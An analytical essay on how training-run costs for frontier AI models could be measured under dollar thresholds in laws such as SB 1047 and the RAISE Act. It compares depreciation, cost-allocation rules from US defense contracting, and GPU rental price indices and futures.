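Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, normally include a count of the training steps completed. Multiplying the steps between two checkpoints by the number of tokens per step gives the amount of training between them. If the checkpoints from a 90-day job contain only 80 days' worth of progress at the logged speed, the other ten days went to stoppages or repeated work. An auditor could also rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next. But checkpoints cover only the versions a developer kept. If it deleted a branch of the training, the scheduler's logs may be the only record of the hours that branch used.

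Cloud invoices are strong evidence of how many hours a developer rented and what it paid, because an outside company issued them and expected payment. They rarely show which model the hours were used for. Erben and colleagues treat a provider's usage data as an upper bound on the size of a run, and note that a determined developer could split its work among several providers. Invoices are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

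### Dividing shared costs

Chip-hours measure only the use of the chips. A cluster also needs network equipment, storage, buildings and engineers, which usually serve many jobs at once. An accountant using the market-price method can mostly ignore these shared costs, because a cloud provider's rental price already covers its network, staff and idle machines. If the rule is based on a developer's actual costs, the accountant has to divide the shared costs among the jobs.

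Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network connecting the servers makes up 19% of the cost of a cluster's hardware, and they left out data center buildings, maintenance and data center staff. If the example's installed price of $50,000 per chip includes the same share for the network, a developer that recorded the network in a separate account and forgot to count it would understate the hardware cost of every run by 19%.

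US defense contractors have long faced this problem, since one factory may make aircraft parts for both the government and airlines. The US Cost Accounting Standards govern how large contractors measure costs and assign them to contracts. They were written to stop companies from shifting costs onto government work, whereas an AI developer near a threshold would want to shift costs away from its biggest run. The rules are still useful because they require a company to choose a method and keep to it.

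Standard 418 requires a contractor to have a written policy for distinguishing direct costs, which it can trace to one contract, from indirect costs, which it can't. The contractor then groups the indirect costs into cost pools and divides each pool according to what causes the costs or who benefits from them. For many pools, the standard calls for a measure of the resources each activity consumed or, if that isn't practical, a measure of output, and after that a reasonable substitute. Chip-hours are a kind of machine-hour, which the standard allows as a basis for dividing pools that consist mainly of depreciation, maintenance and utilities.

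| Shared cost | Reasonable way to divide it |
|---|---|
| Network equipment | chip-hours |
| Storage | terabytes stored × days |
| Repair technicians and cluster engineers | chip-hours, or time sheets if they exist |
| Ordinary idle time | chip-hours of work done |

The costs in a pool should also have similar causes. Suppose a pool contains $20 million of network costs and $10 million of storage costs, and a text model uses 80% of the chip-hours but only 20% of the storage. Allocating the whole pool by chip-hours assigns the model $24 million. Splitting the pool in two, and allocating network costs by chip-hours and storage costs by storage used, would assign it $18 million. The developer of a video model, which needs far more storage, would prefer the single pool.

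Under Standard 402, a company that treats a kind of cost as direct in one place can't treat the same kind of cost as indirect elsewhere in similar circumstances. For example, a chat service and a training run might each need $10 million of technicians' time. The standard forbids the developer from charging the service's technicians directly to the service while putting the run's technicians in a pool that both activities share equally. That would assign $15 million to the service and $5 million to the run.

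Standard 403 covers the costs of a company's headquarters, which it calls a home office. The company first assigns whatever costs it can directly to its divisions, then divides other large items, such as a central computing department, according to which divisions cause or benefit from them. The remainder might include the chief executive's salary. If it is large relative to the company's revenue, the standard requires a formula that averages each division's share of payroll, revenue and physical assets. An AI division with 10% of a group's payroll, 2% of its revenue and 48% of its assets would get 20% of the remainder. Including revenue lowers the figure for laboratories that spend heavily before they sell much, so the formula may suit defense contractors better than AI developers. Most of these headquarters costs would be irrelevant under laws like SB 1047, which counted only computing.

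### Idle time

Idle chips lose value as fast as busy ones. If the developer in the example owns its chips and spreads the $50,000 price of each over four years, depreciation is $1.43 per chip for every hour, busy or idle. At that rate, the run's share is $61.6 million. But if the cluster is busy only 80% of the time, charging jobs $1.43 per chip-hour recovers only 80% of what the chips cost. Spreading the full cost over the busy hours raises the rate to $1.78 and the run's share to $77.1 million.

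The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main rulebook for purchasing, distinguishes two kinds of unused equipment. "Idle capacity" is the unused part of a facility that is partly in use, after an allowance for repairs, setup and normal delays. The regulation treats it as an ordinary cost of doing business, which a contractor can generally recover if the capacity was reasonable to have and couldn't sensibly be rented out or sold. "Idle facilities" are completely unused and exceed the contractor's current needs. The contractor normally can't charge for them unless it needs them to handle swings in its workload, or no longer needs them because of events it couldn't have foreseen, in which case it can usually charge for up to a year.

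The same division would work for a cluster. Idle gaps of a few hours or days between jobs are part of the cost of having 20,000 chips ready at once, so the runs should be charged for that time. Runs should not be charged for chips in a neighboring hall that is still waiting for a power connection, since that delay is unrelated to them.

A good objection to charging idle time at all is that it makes a run's cost depend on the rest of the business. If the developer canceled another project and the cluster's utilization fell to 60%, the example run's depreciation would rise to $102.7 million and exceed the threshold by itself, even though the run had not changed. US accounting rules for inventory avoid a similar problem by spreading a factory's fixed costs over its normal level of production and treating the cost of abnormal idle time as a loss. An AI rule could do the same by fixing a normal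 utilization rate, such as 80%, before training begins.

### Amazon's technology budget

Sometimes a company's accounts mix development with day-to-day operations too thoroughly for anyone to trace individual costs. Amazon's accounts were like this in 2005, when it began sharing development costs with a Luxembourg subsidiary. As with Xilinx, a smaller development total meant smaller payments from the subsidiary, and therefore larger US research deductions for Amazon, according to the later appeal ruling, *Amazon.com v. CIR* (2019).

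The Tax Adviser's *Amazon wins transfer-pricing case* (2017) reports that Amazon recorded its spending in six broad categories and did not separate research and development from other operating costs. Amazon devised a multistep formula to estimate the development share, which came to about half of the "technology and content" category. The IRS counted 100% of that category, which increased the subsidiary's payments by $23 million for 2005 and $110 million for 2006.

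In *Amazon v. Commissioner* (2017), the Tax Court required Amazon to show that the category contained more than a trivial amount of costs that served both development and other activities. The court refused to make Amazon prove this cost by cost, as the IRS wanted, partly because the agency's own auditors had not demanded such detail for other categories. After reviewing documents and expert testimony, it found substantial non-development costs in the category. It held that the IRS had abused its discretion by counting the whole category as development costs, and accepted Amazon's formula with some adjustments. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2019, though the appeal was about the price of the technology Amazon had already built.

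An AI regulator could easily face the same dispute. Including idle time, the example run has $77.1 million of depreciation and $8.6 million of power and upkeep, or $85.7 million in total. Suppose a $20 million team of software engineers maintains both the training system and the customer service. Counting half the team's cost brings the total to $95.7 million, and counting all of it brings the total to $105.7 million. After *Amazon*, a regulator would be unwise to insist on the full amount merely because the developer's books don't separate the two uses. But if a court accepts any reasonable formula, the developer has a good reason to keep the costs mixed and choose the formula afterwards. A law could remove that advantage by requiring developers to choose a formula before training, or by counting the whole shared budget unless the developer kept records that divide it.

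### Records for the research tax credit

Many companies already keep some of the necessary records in order to claim the US research tax credit. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code lets a company count wages, supplies and payments to others for the right to use computers in qualified research. Payments for cloud chips can qualify if the chips are used for experiments, but not if they are used to serve customers. A company that claims the credit for a large cloud bill therefore needs some basis for dividing the bill between the two uses.

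The IRS has also redesigned the claim form, Form 6765, so that companies report spending by "business component", meaning the product, process or software that the research was for. In the new section, companies report the components that make up 80% of their research spending (at most 50 components) and list computer rental separately from wages and supplies. The IRS made the section optional at first and planned to require it for tax years beginning in 2026, with exceptions for smaller claimants.

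These records are useful partly because a company wants its research spending to look large when it claims a credit, but small when it measures itself against a cost threshold. If a company claimed $150 million of computer rental for a single model and then told a safety regulator that the model had cost $80 million, it would have to explain the difference.

The two figures would never match exactly. A business component might be a whole family of models, and a training run can span two tax years. The credit also generally excludes research done outside the United States. The largest gap is for developers that own their chips, because the credit does not cover depreciation. A company that trains entirely on its own hardware may report no computer rental.

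## Costing hardware the developer owns

The ownership-cost method charges a run for its share of what the developer spends to buy, finance and operate its own hardware. The largest part is usually depreciation:

depreciation per chip-hour = (installed price − expected resale value) ÷ (years of life × 8,760 hours)

If the hardware lasts four years and has no resale value, depreciation for the example run is $61.6 million. Power and upkeep, at $0.20 per chip-hour, add $8.6 million. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would account for about 13 of those 20 cents, leaving 7 for repairs and technicians.

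| Basis for the cost | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|
| Market rent of $3.00 | $129.6 million |
| Ownership, three-year life | $90.8 million |
| Ownership, four-year life | $70.3 million |
| Ownership, six-year life | $49.7 million |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | $1 billion |

The ownership figures leave out idle time and the cost of capital, and none of them reaches the $100 million threshold. They would reach it only if the developer assumed that its chips last less than about 2.7 years. The acquisition cost is $1 billion, ten times the threshold, but it would be the same for a run of any length. It therefore reflects the developer's wealth more than the size of the run.

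### Price, resale value and pattern

The installed price should include the rest of the server and the network as well as the accelerators. When Cottier and colleagues knew only the price of a chip, they usually multiplied it by 1.64 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to include the network between servers. Nvidia's A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that by the A100's own server factor of 1.66 and the network factor of 1.23 gives an installed price of about $30,600, so a developer that counted only the accelerators would leave out about half the hardware cost.

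A company that designs its own chips has no purchase price to use. For Google's TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and a price of $12,119 for a chip of equal performance on the open market. They used the geometric mean, $5,176. The low figure leaves out the cost of designing the chip, and the high one includes another chipmaker's markup. Either figure is defensible, but they differ by more than a factor of five, so a law has to specify which one to use.

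Counting expected resale value favors the developer because it lowers the run's cost. If the developer expects to sell each chip for $10,000 after four years, it depreciates only $40,000 per chip, and the run's cost falls from $70.3 million to $58.0 million. The developer makes this forecast itself, and no one can check it until years later.

The accountant also has to choose a depreciation pattern. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year, while accelerated methods charge more in the early years. One common accelerated method, double-declining balance, would charge a third of the remaining book value (the part of the price not yet depreciated) each year on a six-year life. A run in the first year would then cost $90.8 million, compared with $49.7 million under straight-line depreciation, even with the same six-year life.

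Straight-line depreciation has the odd result that once a developer has fully depreciated its chips, further use costs only power and upkeep. The example run would cost $8.6 million on a five-year-old cluster with a four-year accounting life.

### Charging a run for lost market value

Cottier and colleagues avoided that result by charging each run for the market value its chips lost while it lasted. Their formula has two steps:

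value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of the run ≈ value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

The 0.14 comes from the rate at which new chips had been improving, about 38% more computing per dollar each year. An existing chip therefore loses about 28% of its value each year. The 0.322 is the same improvement rate expressed as a continuous rate, which is used to calculate the loss over short periods.

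| Age of the chips at the start | Lost market value, plus power and upkeep | Straight line over four years, plus power and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| New | $88.1 million | $70.3 million |
| One year | $66.2 million | $70.3 million |
| Two years | $50.4 million | $70.3 million |
| Five years | $24.5 million | $8.6 million |

This is closer to what the developer gives up by using the chips, since it could otherwise have sold them. But the result depends on the rate at which chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues gave a range of 0.10 to 0.18, which would put the cost of the example run on new chips between $65.4 million and $110.8 million. The range mattered less in their study, where the low end reduced costs by 15% on average and the high end raised them by 10%. A faster rate means that chips lose more value during a run, but also that older chips are worth less when it starts. These effects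 partly cancel for older chips, but only the first applies to new ones.

The formula also assumes that hardware improves smoothly, but existing chips probably lose the most value when a better one comes out. An accountant could use resale prices instead, if enough used chips were sold to make those prices reliable.

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models that had been among the ten largest by computation when they appeared. They built a database of 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. They estimated that GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at about $40 million for hardware and energy, and that Gemini Ultra cost about $30 million. OpenAI's partner Microsoft had bought the machines for GPT-4 at an estimated cost of $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run.

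Cottier and colleagues estimated that the same models cost about twice as much on average at cloud rental prices as at ownership costs. Rent has to cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit, which the ownership estimates left out. The example is consistent with this, as its market-price cost is 1.8 times its ownership cost, assuming a four-year hardware life.

Estimates made from outside a company are rough. For models trained on chips that anyone can buy, Cottier and colleagues gave an error range of 0.3 to 4 times the ownership estimate. That puts GPT-4's cost between $12 million and $160 million, so a regulator could not have used the study to determine whether it was above or below $100 million. Most of the uncertainty came from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours, both of which the developer knows.

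Very few developers had published figures that could test the estimates. Meta's log for its OPT-175B model gave a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the ownership estimate only $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the total project budget implied about $1.2 million for the main run, against a rental estimate of $2 million and an ownership estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The ownership estimates were too low in both cases, but two models are a small sample, and the developers' figures may have reflected rental prices.

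Cottier and colleagues recommended the ownership method for the largest models wherever the data allow it. Epoch AI's more recent estimates have often returned to rental prices, because outsiders seldom know what a company paid for its chips. One such estimate, from Denain and Wu's comparison, is about $480 million for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. If the rental method still gave twice the cost of the ownership method, the ownership figure would be around $240 million, but chip prices and rents have both changed since 2023.

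### How long AI chips last

The life of a chip has become a public argument because it affects the profits of some of the world's largest companies. Their annual reports contain these changes for servers:

| Company | Change in assumed life | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | four to six years | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | four to six years | January 2023 |
| Amazon | five to six years | January 2024 |
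| Amazon | six to five years, for some servers | January 2025 |
| Meta | five to five and a half years, for most servers | January 2025 |

Meta expected its change to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion in 2025. Amazon made the opposite change in the same month, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and expected it to reduce operating income by about $700 million that year. A change like Amazon's would raise the cost of the example run from $49.7 million to $58.0 million with no change to the hardware.

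In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US mortgage market before 2008, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. He argued that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, so companies buying its chips should not be assuming longer useful lives for them. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

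Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and depreciates them over six years, also disagreed with Burry. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that its A100s were fully booked and that, when a contract ended, the company had rented a batch of newer H100s to a new customer at about 95% of the original price. Both companies have an interest in long depreciation periods, and a chip shortage can keep old chips in use for longer than in a normal market.

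Cottier and colleagues treated progress in hardware, rather than physical wear, as the main reason chips lose value. They calculated that the failures during BLOOM's training would imply an average chip life of 3.7 years if every failure had destroyed a chip, but they expected Nvidia to repair or replace most of the faulty ones.

Burry and Nvidia could both be largely right for the purpose of costing a training run. A chip might train the largest models for two or three years and then serve customers for another three. It would last six years but lose most of its value in the first three. Using accelerated depreciation handles this better than debating the number of years, because it assigns more of the cost to the large runs that use chips when they are new.

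### Adding a charge for capital

Depreciation leaves out the cost of having $1 billion tied up in hardware, and Cottier and colleagues left that cost out too. A developer that borrowed the money pays interest, and one that used its shareholders' money gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere.

US defense contractors generally can't charge the government for the interest they actually pay. Instead, Standard 414 of the Cost Accounting Standards lets them charge "an imputed cost" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002), which is calculated by formula rather than taken from a bill. The contractor multiplies the book value of its equipment and buildings by an interest rate that the Treasury sets (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The rate for the second half of 2026 is 4.75%, which the U.S. Treasury's *Prompt Payment* page lists as the interest agencies owe on late bills.

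For a new cluster, the charge is $1 billion × 4.75% × 90 ÷ 365, or about $11.7 million. This ignores the small fall in book value during the run.

| Assumed life | No capital charge | Charge at 4.75% | Charge at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $90.8 million | $102.5 million | $120.4 million |
| Four years | $70.3 million | $82.0 million | $99.9 million |
| Six years | $49.7 million | $61.4 million | $79.3 million |

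With the capital charge, the three-year figure passes $100 million. The 12% column shows what could happen if each company used its own cost of capital. A start-up whose investors expect high returns would report a much larger cost than an established company for the same run on the same chips. That difference makes little sense in a safety law, even if it may be accurate as economics. A single public rate is better, also because a company could argue about its own rate indefinitely.

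An AI rule should leave chips held under ordinary operating leases out of the base for the capital charge, since the rent already covers the owner's cost of capital. The Cost Accounting Standards Board took this approach in a 2025 final rule on lease accounting, which clarified that such leases stay out of the base even though accounting rules now put them on a company's balance sheet.

### Retirement records and gains on disposal

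A defense contractor that recovers its costs from the government has a reason to depreciate equipment quickly, while a developer near a cost threshold would prefer to do it slowly. Standard 409, which dates from 1975, was a response to contractors depreciating equipment too quickly, but much of it would also work against developers who do it too slowly.

Under *Part 9904* of the federal procurement rules, contractors had to record the age at which they retired a sample of each major type of equipment, and use those records to estimate how long new equipment would last. In one of the standard's examples, a company's milling machines had lasted 14 years on average, so it had to assume 14 years for a new one unless it could show that circumstances had changed. A contractor could cite faster obsolescence, for instance, but had to justify any life shorter than its records supported.

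An AI rule would have to reverse that burden and make developers justify longer service lives. It would also need a different default for companies with no records. Standard 409 assigned them a minimum life from tax guidelines, which is six years for ordinary business computers. A new AI developer would readily accept six years because that gives the lowest ownership cost in the example. A maximum of perhaps four years would be a safer default until the developer had its own retirement records.

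Standard 409 also corrected wrong estimates. If a contractor sold equipment for more than its book value, it had to credit the gain against its depreciation costs, up to the amount it had already depreciated. A loss increased those costs. The adjustment was made in the year of the sale, which is a problem for a threshold that applies to one run. Suppose the developer in the example assumes a six-year life and scraps the chips after three. It would record a loss of $25,000 per chip, long after it had reported the run at $49.7 million instead of the $90.8 million that hindsight shows was correct. A regulator could reopen the old calculation, or at least require the shorter life for the developer's next cluster.

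The Cost Accounting Standards Board rescinded most of Standard 409, effective August 7, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026). It kept only three provisions. One lets the government and a contractor agree on a shorter life for special equipment, and another keeps the treatment of gains and losses. Under the third, a contractor that transfers equipment at a price that is not arm's length must take the gain or loss if the new holder disposes of it within 12 months. The Board removed the requirement for retirement records and the burden of proof.

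The Cost Accounting Standards Board gave its reasons for the repeal of Standard 409 in its 2025 proposal, *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*. In 1975 many contractors copied the accelerated depreciation on their tax returns. Ordinary accounting rules now forbid that in financial reports if it departs too far from an asset's useful life. Contractors also still have to disclose their methods and follow them consistently. One commenter objected that disputes over general accounting rules would be harder to resolve than disputes over a specific standard. The Defense Contract Audit Agency's guide for government auditors, *Practitioner Album for Final Rule on Conformance of CAS to GAAP*, lists the accounting rules that replace Standard 409.

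Those rules would be less useful for an AI threshold. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta followed them while choosing useful lives from four to six years, a range that makes a difference of $20.6 million in the example. A legislature that wanted the old tests would have to write them into its own law, because a reference to Standard 409 would now incorporate very little.

### Write-downs, old chips and leasebacks

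The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-11 Depreciation* covers several other ways to change the cost of equipment, including write-downs, in which a company reduces an asset's book value because the asset has lost value. If the developer in the example wrote its chips down by half just before the run, four-year depreciation would fall from $61.6 million to $30.8 million. The regulation limits the depreciation contractors can claim to what it would have been without the write-down. An AI rule could use the same amount as a minimum.

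The regulation also bars contractors from charging depreciation on equipment they have already fully depreciated, so that the government doesn't pay for it twice. But the government and the contractor can agree on a reasonable charge for using such equipment, taking into account its cost, its total estimated useful life, any extra upkeep or lost efficiency due to age, and past depreciation. A similar charge for AI chips would keep a run on a five-year-old cluster from looking almost free. The market-value formula would put the cost of that run at $15.9 million before power and upkeep.

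In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment or property and immediately rents it back. A contractor could use one to replace low depreciation on an old building with a high market rent. The regulation therefore caps the rent a contractor can claim at the costs it could have claimed if it had kept the property, starting from the book value on the date of the lease and adjusting for any gain or loss on the sale. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Gains and Losses* (2005) explains that such a deal should neither benefit nor harm the contractor. The calculation can still be difficult. *What Is the Allowable Amount of Cost That Can Be Charged After*, by the consultancy Redstone GCI, describes a March 2025 decision in which a contract appeals board had to work through it for a building that Parsons, an engineering company, had sold and leased back.

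An AI developer would want a low rent, and could get one by accepting a low sale price. If it sold its new $1 billion cluster for $700 million, the buyer could recover that money over four years by charging rent of about $1.00 per chip-hour. The run's cost, including power and upkeep, would fall from $70.3 million to about $51.8 million, and the developer would record the other $300 million as a loss on the sale. Costing the run as if the developer still owned the chips at their original book value would return the figure to $70.3 million. For this purpose, the contractors' cap would also have to be a minimum.

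### Buying a cluster under the FRONTIER Act

Because the FRONTIER Act counts "amounts paid or incurred", a company that bought the $1 billion cluster entirely for development would seem to count the full price at once. Later depreciation doesn't count, because it isn't a new payment and including it would count the same chips twice. A company could argue that accountants describe depreciation as "incurred" every year, but then its bookkeeping would determine when the spending counted, which the definition seems designed to prevent.

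A smaller problem is when to count deposits, which chip buyers may pay many months before delivery. The definition covers money paid or incurred, but the test for each tier in the US House of Representatives bill counts only what the developer "incurred" in the past 36 months. A deposit might count when the company pays it, when the chips arrive, or, by mistake, on both dates. Counting each dollar once, on the earlier date, would solve this.

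Counting purchases in full treats owners and renters very differently. Suppose one company buys the example cluster for development, while another rents 20,000 chips all year at $3.00 an hour. Both have enough revenue to meet the other half of the test for a large frontier developer. The buyer reaches the $1 billion spending figure on the day it buys, while the renter, spending $525.6 million a year, takes almost 23 months. After 36 months, the purchase drops out of the buyer's total even if the chips are still training models. The renter's total stays at about $1.6 billion for as long as it keeps renting.

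The bill doesn't deduct money from resale either. A company that bought the cluster for $1 billion and sold it a year later for $700 million would still be counted as having spent $1 billion. If it leased the cluster back, the rent would count as well. If the company instead had a bank buy the chips and lease them to it from the start, only the rent would count, and the company could delay reaching the threshold for years.

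When chips also serve customers, it is unclear how much of the spending on them is "attributable" to development. If 60% of the chip-hours on a $1 billion cluster go to development, the obvious figure is $600 million, but nobody knows the percentage on the day of purchase. Suppose the company uses the cluster 90% for development in the first year and 30% in each of the next two. Based on use to date, $900 million is attributable after one year and only $500 million after three. The developer could start with a forecast and correct it from its scheduler records at each monthly check. Its total could then fall without any change in what it had spent, which is awkward, but the total would reflect how the chips were used.

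A developer might instead claim that it bought the cluster for its customers and trains models only when demand is low. It could then argue that the development share is zero, because it would have bought the same chips anyway. The word "attributable" may be loose enough to allow this. Splitting the cost by chip-hours would still count $300 million if development used 30% of the cluster's working time, regardless of why the company said it bought the chips.

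## Using the market price of cloud computing

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act priced every chip-hour at the average market rent, which avoided arguments about depreciation, resale value and the cost of capital. Under that rule, the developer in the example could not lower its total from $90.8 million to $49.7 million by assuming that its chips last six years instead of three.

In 2024, California's legislators amended SB 1047 to cover a model only if its training used $100 million of computing at market prices, as well as 10^26 operations. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post from that year, Zvi Mowshowitz disliked the new dollar test but welcomed the use of market prices to calculate fines. He argued that relying on a company's own account of its spending would have invited "Hollywood Accounting", in which film studios arrange their books so that successful films show no profit. In the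 final text in AGORA, the fine for a first violation that caused harm was at most 10% of the market cost of the model's computing. For the example run, the maximum would be $13.0 million, compared with $5.0 million if it were based on the six-year ownership cost.

The method depends on there being an average market price to look up.

### List prices and negotiated prices

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still in heavy use, has the best-documented rental prices. As of November 2026, renting one on demand, meaning with no commitment, cost between about $2 and $12 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the chip-rental marketplace Akash. The guide cites a market median of about $3.39.

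Much of the spread comes from what the seller includes. GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) explains that the largest cloud companies rent H100s in whole machines of eight, with processors, memory and support. In June it listed $6.88 per chip at Amazon, $10.98 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft. Two smaller companies, Vultr and Hyperstack, charged about $2.30 and $1.90, though Hyperstack's price was for a version of the chip with slower connections. The example run would cost $296.8 million at the simple average of all five prices, $6.87, and $90.7 million at the average of the two smaller companies' prices, $2.10. Weighting each price by sales would be better than either, but the sellers don't publish their volumes.

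Even a single company's list price can be hard to establish. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) puts Microsoft's price at $6.98, just over half of GPUPriceBook's figure.

Large developers rarely pay any of these prices. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, most of the rental market by value consists of privately negotiated contracts for six months or longer. AI laboratories typically sign for four or five years and rent clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 chips, or more. Nobody posts prices for orders that large, so SemiAnalysis has to work them out from the terms of each deal. On-demand prices would be a poor substitute, because nobody could rent 20,000 chips on demand. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

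Applied to the example's 43.2 million chip-hours, five H100 prices from 2026 give very different totals:

| Type of price | Date | Per chip-hour | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | March | $2.35 | $101.5 million |
| Index combining several kinds of price | March | $2.80 | $121.0 million |
| Median on-demand price | November | $3.39 | $146.4 million |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks of time | October | $5.97 | $257.9 million |
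| Microsoft's list price | June | $12.29 | $530.9 million |

The chips in the example are more than twice as fast as H100s, so the table shows only how much the choice of price can change the total cost. A real run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations on H100s would need about 98 million chip-hours.

A price for one chip may also leave out the fast network that joins thousands of them, and the run would be impossible without that network. The US futures regulator believes that prices "can vary dramatically across providers, regions, and contract structures", though Amazon charged the same $5.97 for its prepaid blocks in every region it listed.

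New York's phrase "average published market prices" may include prices from private contracts. It could mean a published average of prices rather than an average of published prices, and SemiAnalysis publishes an average for private contracts.

A law could avoid most of these problems by specifying the product to be priced, such as a one-year rental of at least 1,000 chips in the United States, connected by a network suitable for training. One year is a sensible length because most large specialist cloud providers prefer not to rent for shorter periods.

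### Rental prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The contract column gives the price range for the middle half of one-year deals.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
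| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Both prices fell for two years. Then demand for AI agents and video generation used up the spare chips, and the midpoint of the contract range rose by almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. The composite index fell slightly over the same months. A developer checking whether computing had become more expensive would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which of the publisher's two series it used.

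Newer chips cost more, and their prices are less certain. For Nvidia's B200, which is about as fast as the chip in the example, SemiAnalysis' composite price was $3.68 an hour in April 2026. In May, CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) gave three rates for the B200, depending on the class of provider: $5.98, $6.04 and $11.30. CCIR is a little-known publisher, but customers were already paying Amazon $14 an hour that spring for B200s that Amazon could take back at short notice. At any of these prices, the example run would cost more than $100 million.

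Mowshowitz expected computing to get cheaper much faster. In 2024 he thought that 10^26 operations would probably cost less than $100 million by the end of that year, leaving the dollar figure as the only test that mattered. That many operations take about 70 million hours on H100s at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, or $140 million at the one-year price in late 2024. On B200s, they would cost about $114 million at the April 2026 composite price. But 8-bit training could roughly halve both figures, so he was right about developers that had switched to it.

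### Price indices and futures

A law could refer to a published price index instead of leaving developers to collect prices themselves. Several companies now publish such indexes, but the indexes measure different things.

SemiAnalysis collects prices for its composite every hour from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, and gives the large clouds more weight. For the H100, it adds a survey of contract prices. It rejects sudden price changes that look implausible, which keeps out errors but could also delay recording a real price cut. Its separate one-year index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants. CF Benchmarks collects on-demand prices for a single H100 directly from the systems of specialist clouds and marketplaces. Pulse takes the median on-demand price of the largest clouds and gives each company equal weight, regardless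 of how much it sells.

Silicon Data, another index publisher, collects prices from clouds, data centers and private rentals, according to Yang's *CME to Launch GPU Computing Futures on October 5* (in Chinese). The training company AI CERTs reports that Silicon Data keeps its list of providers private and that in December 2025 it revised several months of past prices. Such a revision could move a finished run across the threshold, so a law that uses an index should rely on the price as first published.

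Few of these publishers are fully independent of the market. SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find chips to rent and arranges some of the deals it uses to check its index. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, and CME Group has announced plans for futures based on Silicon Data's prices (CME Group, 2026). A regulator should know about these ties before writing an index into law, although they don't show that the prices are wrong.

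CME, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, designed one futures contract for the H100 and one for the B200. Each represents 730 chip-hours, about a month of one chip, and settles in cash according to the index, without delivery of any computing. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) provides for contracts covering 36 consecutive months. The prices of these contracts would help a developer that has to forecast the cost of a run before it begins, as SB 1047 would have required.

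CME planned to start trading compute futures on October 5, 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) extended its review to November 9 because of "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026).

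The CFTC's concerns about compute price indices also apply to a cost threshold. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC points out that some indices rely on posted rates that sellers control, and asks what would stop a seller from changing its rate to move the index. It also asks whether any existing price series is reliable, timely, public and based on a market with enough trading. An index that doesn't meet those criteria for futures would also be a weak basis for deciding who has to obey a safety law.

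### Chips with one seller or none

Google has rented out its AI chips, called TPUs, mainly through its own cloud. The "average market price" of a TPU is therefore close to whatever Google charges, so Google would be setting the price used to cost its own training runs. It is unlikely to cut prices for every customer just to escape a safety law, but it could post a low price for a sold-out chip at almost no cost.

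Other chips are never rented out, because the company that designed them uses them all. An accountant could price them by comparing them with a chip that many companies rent. If an in-house chip does 60% as much useful work per hour as the chip in the example, its price would be 60% of $3.00, or $1.80. The example run would take 72 million hours on the slower chip and still cost $129.6 million. Tax authorities make similar comparisons when related companies trade with each other.

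Giving every operation the same price is fair between chips, but the dollar test then adds nothing to the compute test. The result also depends on which rented chip the accountant uses for comparison. The premium for renting a B200 over an H200 fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and was back at $1.80 by the following spring, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

### Which day's price

Both laws used the price at the start of training. The example run costs less than $100 million at any rent below about $2.31, and the H100's one-year price crossed that level between February and March 2026. Suppose the example's chips had followed the same prices. The choice of date would then decide whether the law applied, but not always in the same direction:

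| Method | Run starting December 2024 | Run starting March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the run starts | $86.4 million | $101.5 million |
| Average of the latest 12 months | $102.1 million | $81.2 million |
| Previous calendar year's average, fixed each January | $130.1 million | $79.9 million |

These figures use the midpoint of each contract range. An average of past prices overstates a run's cost when prices are falling and understates it when they are rising.

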